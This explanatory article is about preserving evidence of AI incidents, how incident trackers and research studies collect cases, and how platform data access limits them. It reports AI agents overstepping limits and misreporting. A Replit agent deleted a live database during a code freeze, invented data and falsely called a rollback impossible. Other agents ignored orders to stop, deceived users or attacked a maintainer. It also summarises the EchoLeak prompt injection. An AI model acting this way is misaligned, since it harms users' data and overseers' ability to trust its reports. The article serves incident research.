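# Preserving evidence of AI incidents when platforms restrict data access

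## What evidence does an AI incident leave, and who holds it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or the environment. Examples include a lawyer filing a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot invented, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a fraudster using a cloned voice to talk someone into a bank transfer. Most of the evidence these incidents leave is digital. Several parties hold parts of it, and each can usually delete its own part without telling the others.

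Incident trackers, the public databases and monitors that collect and classify AI incidents, rely mainly on evidence that reaches the open web. The records that would explain why a system behaved as it did tend to stay with the company that runs it.

### Incidents and hazards

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the database's editors record documented claims of harm without ruling on every fact in them. In a "near harm" event, the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something independent of the system stopped it. An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects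 its own fault and shuts down. The database classifies a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone separately, as an "issue".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own AI Incidents Monitor, counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broader definition that includes events that "did or could have caused harm". The robot that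 a worker switched off in time is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under Wei and Heim's. Anyone comparing totals from two trackers first needs to check whether each one counts events that could have caused harm but didn't.

### Four questions the evidence has to answer

People tend to argue about four questions at once after an AI incident: whether the event happened, whether the AI system caused it, how often it happens, and who knew about it. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be useless for another.

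A screenshot and an admission may be enough to establish that something happened, but causation is harder to establish. Atherton and McGregor give editors a but-for test: would this harm probably have come about in much the same way without the system? Nobody observed what would have happened without it, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, concede that the answer can be unattainable. Even when the answer is no, it shows only that the system was one cause of the harm, not how much of the blame belongs to its developer, its operator or its user.

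Working out how often a system fails requires both the number of failures and the number of uses. A hundred screenshots of the same failure could come from ten thousand sessions or from a hundred million, and normally only the operator can count sessions. Showing that the operator knew about the failure requires dated internal documents, such as earlier complaints, test results, or a ticket that an engineer closed.

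### Three layers of evidence

**Public traces** are the posts, screenshots, news reports and share links that anyone can look up. A transcript is the record of what a user and an AI system wrote and did in one session. A share link is a public web address that the user creates and where the AI company displays that transcript. A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because the company's server delivers the text, whereas anyone with an editing program can alter a screenshot. It is also easier to lose, because the user can withdraw it and the company can switch it off. Authors and platforms can likewise remove posts, and publishers can remove news reports. None of these has a fixed lifetime. A post may stay online for ten years or disappear the same afternoon, often because its author no longer wants the attention.

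**The user's or deployer's own records** include saved transcripts, files the system changed, backups, emails and invoices. (A deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system into use in a real setting, such as a hospital or law firm.) These records last as long as their owner keeps them, but repairing the damage after an incident can overwrite evidence. Much of what users think of as their own record is also stored in online accounts, where the provider's deletion rules apply.

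**The AI company's records** are the richest. They include logs, which are automatic records of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. The company also knows which model version and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of every conversation) were in use, and whether an automated safety filter flagged the session. Many products use another firm's model through an API, an interface that lets one program request answers or data from another under the owner's terms. In those cases, the firm that sells the product holds some of the logs and the firm that built the model holds others.

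AI companies may keep logs for only a short, fixed period. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that, as of August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, unless the law required it. Anthropic's two-year exception covers misuse by users, so it does not extend the 30-day default when the system fails a person who broke no rule. A prompt complaint can help, because OpenAI's users can attach a conversation ID to a report, which lets the company find the matching logs if it still has them.

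### What an investigator needs to find a cause

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a database. They borrowed from aviation investigators the idea that an accident is the end of a chain of causes, and they divide those causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden hostile instructions. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

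To test one explanation against another, an investigator needs three bodies of information:

- *Activity logs.* These cover the system prompt, the user's prompts, whatever the agent read from outside, the inputs and outputs of each scaffolding component, the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes out before acting), its actions, and timestamps and identifiers that tie all this together.
- *System details.* The exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of recent changes. In serious cases investigators may need access to the same version in the same environment, so that they can run the event again.
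- *Information about tools.* Which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it got access, what errors came back, and what state the tool was in before, during and after.

The items are not equally useful. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme the user's prompts, which are what a complainant typically has, bear only on contextual factors. Reasoning traces and recorded actions bear on all three kinds. (Traces need some care: Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.)

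EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed, shows the gap between what is public about an AI flaw and what outsiders need to know to assess the fix. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. The public advisories describe this attack, but not whether Copilot processed the hidden text as a request from its user or identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. These two faults probably call for different repairs, and an outsider cannot tell whether the patch addressed the right one.

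Public reports rarely contain any of this. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases largely from news articles. Journalists seldom see logs, and the person who reports an incident often never had them. Logs can contain a lot of personal data, and system prompts and scaffolding are commercial property, so companies have legitimate reasons to withhold them as well as self-interested ones. Some laws now require companies to keep or report part of this material, but Paeth and colleagues point out that a log may never have captured the relevant detail, or that someone may have corrupted or destroyed the log.

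### The Replit database, July 2025

Replit is a browser-based service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the subscription-software community SaaStr, was building an app with it and posting about the experience on X. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts by date. He was delighted on 17 July, but the next day he announced that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

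The evidence was a set of chat screenshots. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes an exchange in which Lemkin asks the agent whether it deleted the whole database without permission. The agent's reply, in bullet points, is yes, and it includes the phrases "catastrophic failure on my part" and "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the damage, the agent returned 95 out of 100.

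At first, the only evidence that Replit's agent had deleted a production database was Lemkin's account and his screenshots, which The Register described as showing what "appear to be" Replit messages. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then posted that the "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database", as Fortune (2025) reported. His admission is stronger evidence than all the screenshots, because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own product.

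The extent of the harm is less certain than the coverage suggests. The usual figures, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, appear in the agent's own message, and Lemkin's later account on SaaStr repeats them, including the plus sign. They may well be right, but the same agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The data was recovered, though accounts differ on who recovered it. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a press interview with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry with AI-generated text, wrongly lists "permanent data loss" among its reasons for classing the event as an incident. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page is more accurate, since it uses the qualifier "reportedly" and mentions a delayed recovery.

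The agent's confession made the headlines, but it is close to useless as evidence of what caused the incident. Lemkin's question already contained the answer, and a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what the system did. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but it worked on 19 July. In the confession, the agent described the freeze as a protection "specifically designed" to prevent such damage, whereas Lemkin later wrote that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, which Lemkin says included eleven warnings in capital letters.

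More mundane statements gave better evidence about the cause. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that keeping the two apart had until then "required manual configuration by the developer", meaning the person building the app. The agent could therefore destroy live data because of a default setting, and it is debatable whether the default or the customer who left it unchanged is to blame. The setting does not explain why the agent issued the command.

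Lemkin's public account leaves gaps that only logs could fill. The Stack noted that he never posted the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. By his account, the agent ran its destructive commands after its database queries had come back empty. If so, it may have been querying the wrong place, or an earlier step may have already removed the data. A timestamped database log would distinguish between these explanations within minutes. The model's recorded input would also show whether the eleven warnings were still in the text it was working from when it acted, after what Lemkin estimated was more than 100 hours of work.

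Those records had at least two possible holders. Replit ran the agent and the database. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so Anthropic may also have held the models' inputs and outputs. Under Anthropic's 30-day default, these would have expired around 17 August 2025. Lemkin's own copy was at risk much sooner. Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". If the feature worked as described, the rollback that restored the data also removed the conversation about its loss from Lemkin's workspace. According to Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback still returns the conversation to its earlier state, but users can now roll forward again until they make new changes. Screenshots were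 already on X by 19 July, partly because Lemkin happened to be a customer who posts a lot.

The public record contains almost nothing on the remaining two questions. Nobody outside Replit can tell how many other customers had a shared database and an agent with write access to it, or how many lost data and quietly restored it. Replit evidently knew that separation took manual work, since its spokesperson said so. Masad's team began rolling out automatic separation over the following weekend. Replit may have reacted quickly to a surprise, or it may have already planned the fix because someone had raised the problem before. The speed of the rollout is equally consistent with both explanations, but the dates on Replit's internal tickets would show which is correct.

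## How do incident trackers find their cases, and what do they miss?

The deletion of Lemkin's database entered both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor through press reports, as most of their entries do. If a victim says nothing publicly, or posts about an incident and nobody notices, the trackers usually miss it, and nobody knows how often this happens.

### From article to entry

People add cases to the AI Incident Database by hand. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event. The database defines an incident as the editors' short account of one event, and a report as a source document attached to it. A second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit over it, becomes another report. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025, when *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,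 Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between one and 58 reports for each incident. By about the middle of 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

Few people take up the invitation to submit. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues tallied, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors find cases passively, by reading an article about an incident and sending it in. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that one editor had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. A rise in the monthly count can therefore reflect one editor's activity rather than an increase in AI incidents. The Guardian was the most common source, followed by The Verge and the New York Times. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection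 Methodology* acknowledges the limits of this approach and advises readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", the ones that gained enough notoriety for the popular or research press to cover them.

The OECD's monitor runs almost entirely on software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in its version of September 2025, sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. The monitor takes the clusters tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
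2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in a cluster separately, and the most common label wins. A cluster that starts as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles come out as hazards.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title, the summary and details such as severity, working from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
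5. The software looks up the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and the model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them.

The same page gives the number of incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Automation makes the monitor fast, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Since reporting on a serious incident can continue for years, through lawsuits and anniversaries, Mengesha and colleagues expect single incidents to be split across several entries. The model also writes its summary only once, when the entry is created, so there is no obvious way for a correction published the following week to reach the summary. That may be why the Replit entry still lists a permanent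 data loss.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a public Google Sheet. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider because a controversy is enough for inclusion. One entry, for example, concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents there on 5 May 2024, but that count is now two and a half years old and is a poor guide to the sheet's present size.

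### What a tracker keeps of its sources

The AI Incident Database keeps the text of an article even if the publisher takes it down. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to enter each source's complete text, web address and download date. Editors remove menus, advertisements and cookie notices but must not paraphrase. The database also offers weekly snapshots for download, so outsiders can keep their own copies.

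The tracker stores a transcription of each source rather than a dated copy of the page itself. Editors save the original file or the page's HTML, where possible, only when a source is so badly formed that converting it to plain text required drastic changes. Readers therefore usually can't check the stored text against the original once the page is gone. Screenshots are preserved even less reliably, because the entry form has a field for the address of only one image, and the guide allows that image to be just a picture of the system or place involved. If a victim posted a chat as a screenshot, the only parts that survive may be the sentences a journalist quoted.

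The OECD's methodology includes no step for saving a copy of an article. If the articles about an incident were no longer available, the machine-written summary would remain, but it could not settle a dispute about what they contained. Agarwal and Nene's list of AIAAIC's public columns includes a headline, a description and a "media trigger", but no column for the text of a source.

| Tracker | How cases arrive | Size | What it keeps of a source |
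|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit sources; editors review them | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | Full text, address and download date; the original file only in hard cases |
| OECD monitor | Software classifies clusters of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | A machine-written summary and details of the event; no documented copy of the articles |
| AIAAIC | People submit cases; reviewers check them | 905 incidents (May 2024) | Its own description; no column for source text |

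The trackers' records are hard to combine, which makes it difficult to use one tracker to fill in what another has lost. Agarwal and Nene compared the columns of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found only six that matched: the incident's ID, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Each tracker assigns its own IDs, so anyone who wants to know whether two entries describe the same event has to read both. Only AIAAIC recorded the country and sector, and only the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed. The AI Incident Database has since added a field for the systems involved, so a count today might find seven matching columns.

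### Facts that stay unknown

Full text preserves only what the source knew. Paeth and colleagues, drawing on seven years of running the AI Incident Database, point out that some missing facts exist but editors cannot obtain them, such as the exact configuration of a company's model. Other facts nobody can recover, for example because a customer has altered the system since the event or because nobody counted the people affected. They conclude that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps in the record.

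Companies could voluntarily fill some of these gaps, and the database's editors have tried to get them to do so. Since 2023, the editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added after the tagging began.

One classification scheme used on the database, Goals, Methods and Failures, records uncertainty about each incident. An annotator notes what the system was meant to do, which technique it used and which technical fault led to the harm. The annotator marks each answer as "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting passage from the report and the reasoning behind the choice. Other experts can later upgrade a "potential" cause or downgrade a "known" one. In the Replit case, the missing separation between test and live data would count as "known" because the company confirmed it. The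 idea that Lemkin's warnings had dropped out of the text the model was working from would be "potential" at most.

The labels are a good idea, but when Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied them to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. They also cover only technical causes, so they are of little use for a deepfake scam in which the software worked as its maker intended.

### Where incidents drop out

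Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, and somebody has to recognise it as a failure of AI. A record has to be created and survive, and it has to reach a person willing to report it. The tracker has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the tracker's definition. If seven in ten of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, only about 12 in 100 would get through all six.

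Every filter lets some incidents through more easily than others. An American chatbot that produces something shocking, goes viral and draws a statement from its maker will pass easily. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the money to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. A lack of recorded incidents from a country or industry is therefore very weak evidence that nothing went wrong there.

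Deleted posts and expired logs fall under the third filter, whether a record survives. A deleted post is lost as evidence, and it can no longer prompt the article that would have gotten the case past the remaining filters.

### Searching X for transcripts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has looked for cases without relying on press reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users showed an AI system misbehaving. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's users or developers want. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to meet only one half of the definition. Examples include an agent openly ignoring an order or hiding what it has done.

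The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages:

1. *Collection.* Through X's API, the team gathered posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word suggestive of scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a share link. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. *Screening.* A cheap language model, with instructions to keep anything borderline, reduced these to 183,420.
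3. *Scoring.* A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and any screenshots in it, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the study calls these credible reports.
4. *Merging.* Software grouped posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. After a check of the larger groups, 698 separate incidents remained.

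The study's abstract calls all 183,420 screened posts "transcripts", though fewer than one in 200 passed the scoring step. The rubric for that step measures how strong the evidence is, and the severity of the harm is scored separately.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant: hype, jokes, advertising, hypothetical cases | not counted |
| 1 | An ordinary error, or misuse by the user | not counted |
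| 2 | A claim without evidence | not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with a screenshot or transcript, but gaps in the evidence or context, or innocent explanations that remain plausible | not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that fits scheming-related behaviour better than ordinary error, but is partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
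| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of several planned steps or of notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The only incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The evidence is unusually good because Shambaugh documented the incident himself and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained nothing explicitly designed to provoke such behaviour.

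Most of the other incidents are based on much less evidence, and almost three quarters of them score exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. Raising the minimum to 6 would reduce the total from 698 to 182. The total therefore depends heavily on how well the model can distinguish a 4 from a 5.

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Nine language models then rated the same posts three times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' combined score, with a kappa of 0.77. A combined score is steadier than one person's rating, so a rater as skilled as the experts would tend to agree with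 it more than the experts agree with each other. The model's higher kappa therefore does not show that it is a better judge than the experts.

A bigger problem is that the team hand-picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour of interest, but real examples were rare in the stream of posts the model later scored. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to two in every thousand screened posts, it would produce 367 false reports, about 40% of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot rule out an error rate that small. The team read some incidents closely, but mainly the high-scoring ones and those that showed a behaviour of particular interest.

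The merging step also made mistakes. In one case, the software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the review split them into five incidents. As the study describes them, the first post reported a deletion that matches Lemkin's, the second was a round-up of misbehavior by several agents, the third was "a later report of the production database deletion", and the fifth was a follow-up to the fourth. Lemkin lost his database three months before the study period began, yet the study appears to have counted the loss twice, under the dates of two posts in October and December. A few such errors barely change a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures are based on when incidents were posted about rather than when they happened.

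The study also misses incidents that people don't post on X. Many X users are software developers, so the study favours incidents involving coding agents over those involving, say, chatbots in schools or hospitals, and employees often cannot post what they see at work. The method also depends on access to X's API, and X can change the terms. Most examples in the published paper consist of a one- or two-sentence summary and a permanent link to a post. If the user deletes the post, readers have only the summary.

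### The 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Their statistical tests show that chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The tests cannot show whether AI systems misbehaved more often or more of the misbehaviour became visible, because either change would raise the tracker's count.

**Illustration 1: a rise that never happened.** Suppose that 100 incidents occur in March and another 100 in April. Half of March's incidents leave a public trace that lasts until a tracker finds it. For April's the share is 80%. The tracker records 50 incidents and then 80, and its chart shows a 1.6-fold rise although nothing has changed except visibility. In general:

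observed ratio = true ratio × (later visible share ÷ earlier visible share)

Here that is 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 1.6. The tracker's data give only the product, so separating the two factors requires information from another source.

In the study, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had merely talked more about misbehaving AI, incidents should also have risen about 1.7-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly three unexplained.

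More use of agents could account for much of the increase. During those five months, several companies released models built for long, independent tasks, and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw appeared. The study has no count of sessions, so its data can't show whether agents failed more often or were just used more. Agents may also leave better evidence than chatbots do. A screenshot of a deletion command and an empty folder is easier to score than an evasive answer, so a shift from chatbots to agents could push more posts over the threshold even if no system behaved worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider adoption, a changed tendency to misbehave and changed reporting habits as possible causes, and do not choose between them.

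Publicity may also increase the number of reports. Of the 895 credible reports, 112 are about one story, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her orders to stop. Merging counts those posts as a single incident, but it cannot correct for people who read the story and then posted about incidents of their own.

Deletion could also add to the rise. If the team collected October's posts only after the period ended, users had five months to delete them, but only days to delete the newest posts. Even if the deletion rate is steady, collecting all the posts at once undercounts older posts relative to newer ones. Collecting posts as they appear avoids this.

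The study is strong evidence that agents in ordinary use sometimes ignore explicit instructions or mislead their users about what they have done, since one authentic case of each is enough. It is also fair evidence that the number of well-documented complaints on X grew quickly. It leaves open whether a given session had become more likely to go wrong by March 2026.

### METR's catalogue

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, collects cases from its own tests and from companies rather than from users. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 while testing models that companies had shared with it, and companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents. Three were in an OpenAI blog post and 21 were in Anthropic's system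 cards, which are reports that a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour. METR left out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five cases involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look.

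The catalogue is much smaller than the X collection, but for METR's own tests it includes the transcripts, which news-based trackers seldom get. It is also selective, though in a different way. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's models dominate the public cases, probably because Anthropic published enough detail for METR to use, and a company that published nothing would have no public cases in the catalogue.

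METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 agents, because none of them effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is true of these cases, but extending it to others would be risky, because an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe incidents.

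### What a total can mean

Comparing two trackers' totals requires knowing what each tracker counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Another entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Paeth and colleagues explain that in cases like these, the sources often lack the details editors need to separate one event from the next.

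When Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether chatbots were responding worse to users who talked about suicide or self-harm, the apparent increase in cases from 2024 to 2025 ranged from threefold to more than 5,000-fold, depending on what they counted. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 12 described whole platforms. Counting the people or chatbots behind each entry gave two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

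Mengesha and colleagues then set the trackers aside and used OpenAI's published percentages and figures on chatbot use to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to conversations about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively, so the number of bad responses rose while their share fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the researchers' own model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Still, news articles alone could not have produced this comparison, because it requires an estimate of the total number of conversations. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is similarly cautious and interprets changes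 in the monitor's data as shifts in each theme's share of media coverage.

A further temptation is to use the overlap between two trackers to work out how many incidents both have missed.

Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases nobody listed. Suppose tracker A holds 200 cases, tracker B holds 150, and 60 appear in both. A has found 60 of B's 150 cases, or 40%. If B's cases are a fair sample of all incidents, then A has found about 40% of all incidents too, and the total is about 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The trackers hold 290 different cases between them, so both would have missed about 210.

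The calculation fails if both trackers depend on the news. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 500 of them. A picks up 40% of the covered incidents and B independently picks up 30%. That gives 200 cases, 150 cases and an overlap of 60, as before. The formula again returns 500, but this is now only the number of incidents the press covered. The other 500 could not enter either list, so they don't affect any of the three figures.

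Real trackers are even less independent than that. Both tend to pick up big stories and miss local ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Some cases also pass directly from one list to another. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's incidents. Missed matches between the lists, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a researcher working from six shared columns recognised only 40 of the 60 cases that appear in both lists, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750.

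Shaffer Shane and colleagues drew their list from posts on X, which avoids the shared dependence on news. They report that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they found, but it would be wrong to put that overlap into the formula because the two lists have different criteria. The database requires harm or a near miss, whereas an agent that lies about having saved a file can count as scheming-related even if the user loses nothing. The gap therefore includes both incidents the database missed and events its editors would have rejected.

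## How do platforms' access rules and deletions remove public evidence?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected about 3.4 million posts through X's API for its study of misbehaving AI agents. Anyone who wants to repeat the search needs a budget and X's permission, and will miss any posts that users have since deleted.

Public evidence on platforms disappears in four ways. A platform can close its API or charge more for it. It can forbid people from collecting posts by other means and sue those who do. Authors, the platform or an AI company that owns it can delete posts. Automated moderation can remove a post within minutes, before anyone has copied it.

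### Priced and closed APIs

Twitter's API was mostly free until February 2023, when the company, soon renamed X, announced that it would charge for access. *X/Twitter*, part of a data access index by the research group NetLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), lists the plans that followed: 100 posts a month for free, 15,000 for $200, a million for $5,000, and larger amounts at negotiated prices. In 2026, X replaced the two fixed-price plans with a charge for each item, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026).

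The new prices are no higher for someone who only reads posts. At $0.005 each, 15,000 posts cost $75 and a million still cost $5,000. NetLab UFRJ's researchers think some uses may have become more expensive. That is plausible for anyone who also needs the authors' profiles, because a profile costs twice as much as a post. The think tank's 3.4 million posts would cost about $17,000 and exceed one month's quota. A funded research team can pay that, but a tracker that relies on volunteers probably can't.

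Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024 despite protests from the journalists, watchdog groups and researchers who used it to follow public posts (Ortutay, 2024). Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts applicants only from "qualified academic or nonprofit institutions", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). That excludes most commercial newsrooms, whose articles supply the incident trackers with most of their cases.

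The terms below come from X's July 2026 price list and November 2026 pricing page, Meta's product page and *Frequently asked questions*, SOMAR (2026), and NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*. SOMAR is the University of Michigan archive that hosts one of Meta's two secure environments.

| Service | Who can use it | Price | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| X API | Anyone with a developer account | $0.005 per post, $0.010 per user profile | 3 million posts a month, more by agreement |
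| Meta Content Library API | Researchers whom Meta approves | Free in Meta's environment; in SOMAR's, $371 a month plus $1,000 for new users | 100,000 results per query; 500,000 records per researcher every seven days |
| Reddit Data API | Anyone with an approved account | Free for research and other non-commercial uses | 100 queries a minute |

Meta's quotas are generous, but NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index* reports that researchers cannot move individual posts from the secure environment to their own computers. They can use the library for statistics, such as counting posts about an AI incident, but it is close to useless for preserving those posts as evidence.

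The APIs also return incomplete data. NetLab UFRJ's researchers asked Reddit's API for every post containing "brexit", sorted first by relevance and then by date. Both searches should have returned the same posts, but they returned different numbers of posts with little overlap. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that TikTok's API omitted almost 10,000 advertisements and the videos of at least 1% of creators, and that the error messages did not explain why. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded everything that two test accounts saw on Meta's and TikTok's services during two elections, then looked up the same posts through the research APIs. They concluded that the companies' filters leave researchers with a structurally biased sample.

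If an investigator can't find a post through an API, that is only weak evidence that somebody deleted it, and even weaker evidence that it never existed.

### Terms against scraping

People who cannot get what they need from an API can scrape, which means using software to collect pages as a browser displays them. Under X's developer guidelines, the penalty for scraping is a permanent ban. Under its terms of service, anyone who breaks the terms by viewing more than a million posts in 24 hours also owes X $15,000 per million posts, three times the API price. The clause took effect in November 2024, and ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access US* (2026) found it still in the terms on 1 October 2026.

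X seems to have written the clause in response to a case it lost. It had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform, and claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal court in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says X's New Terms of Service Will Stifle Independent Research*, the suit failed because the only losses X could identify came from what the group had published. The clause sets an agreed sum per million posts, so X does not have to prove any loss. X appealed the dismissal, and according to the institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, the appeal court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and has yet to decide.

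The clause alone should rarely affect incident research because its threshold is so high. The think tank, for example, collected an average of about 22,000 posts a day over five months. The general ban on scraping, however, has no threshold.

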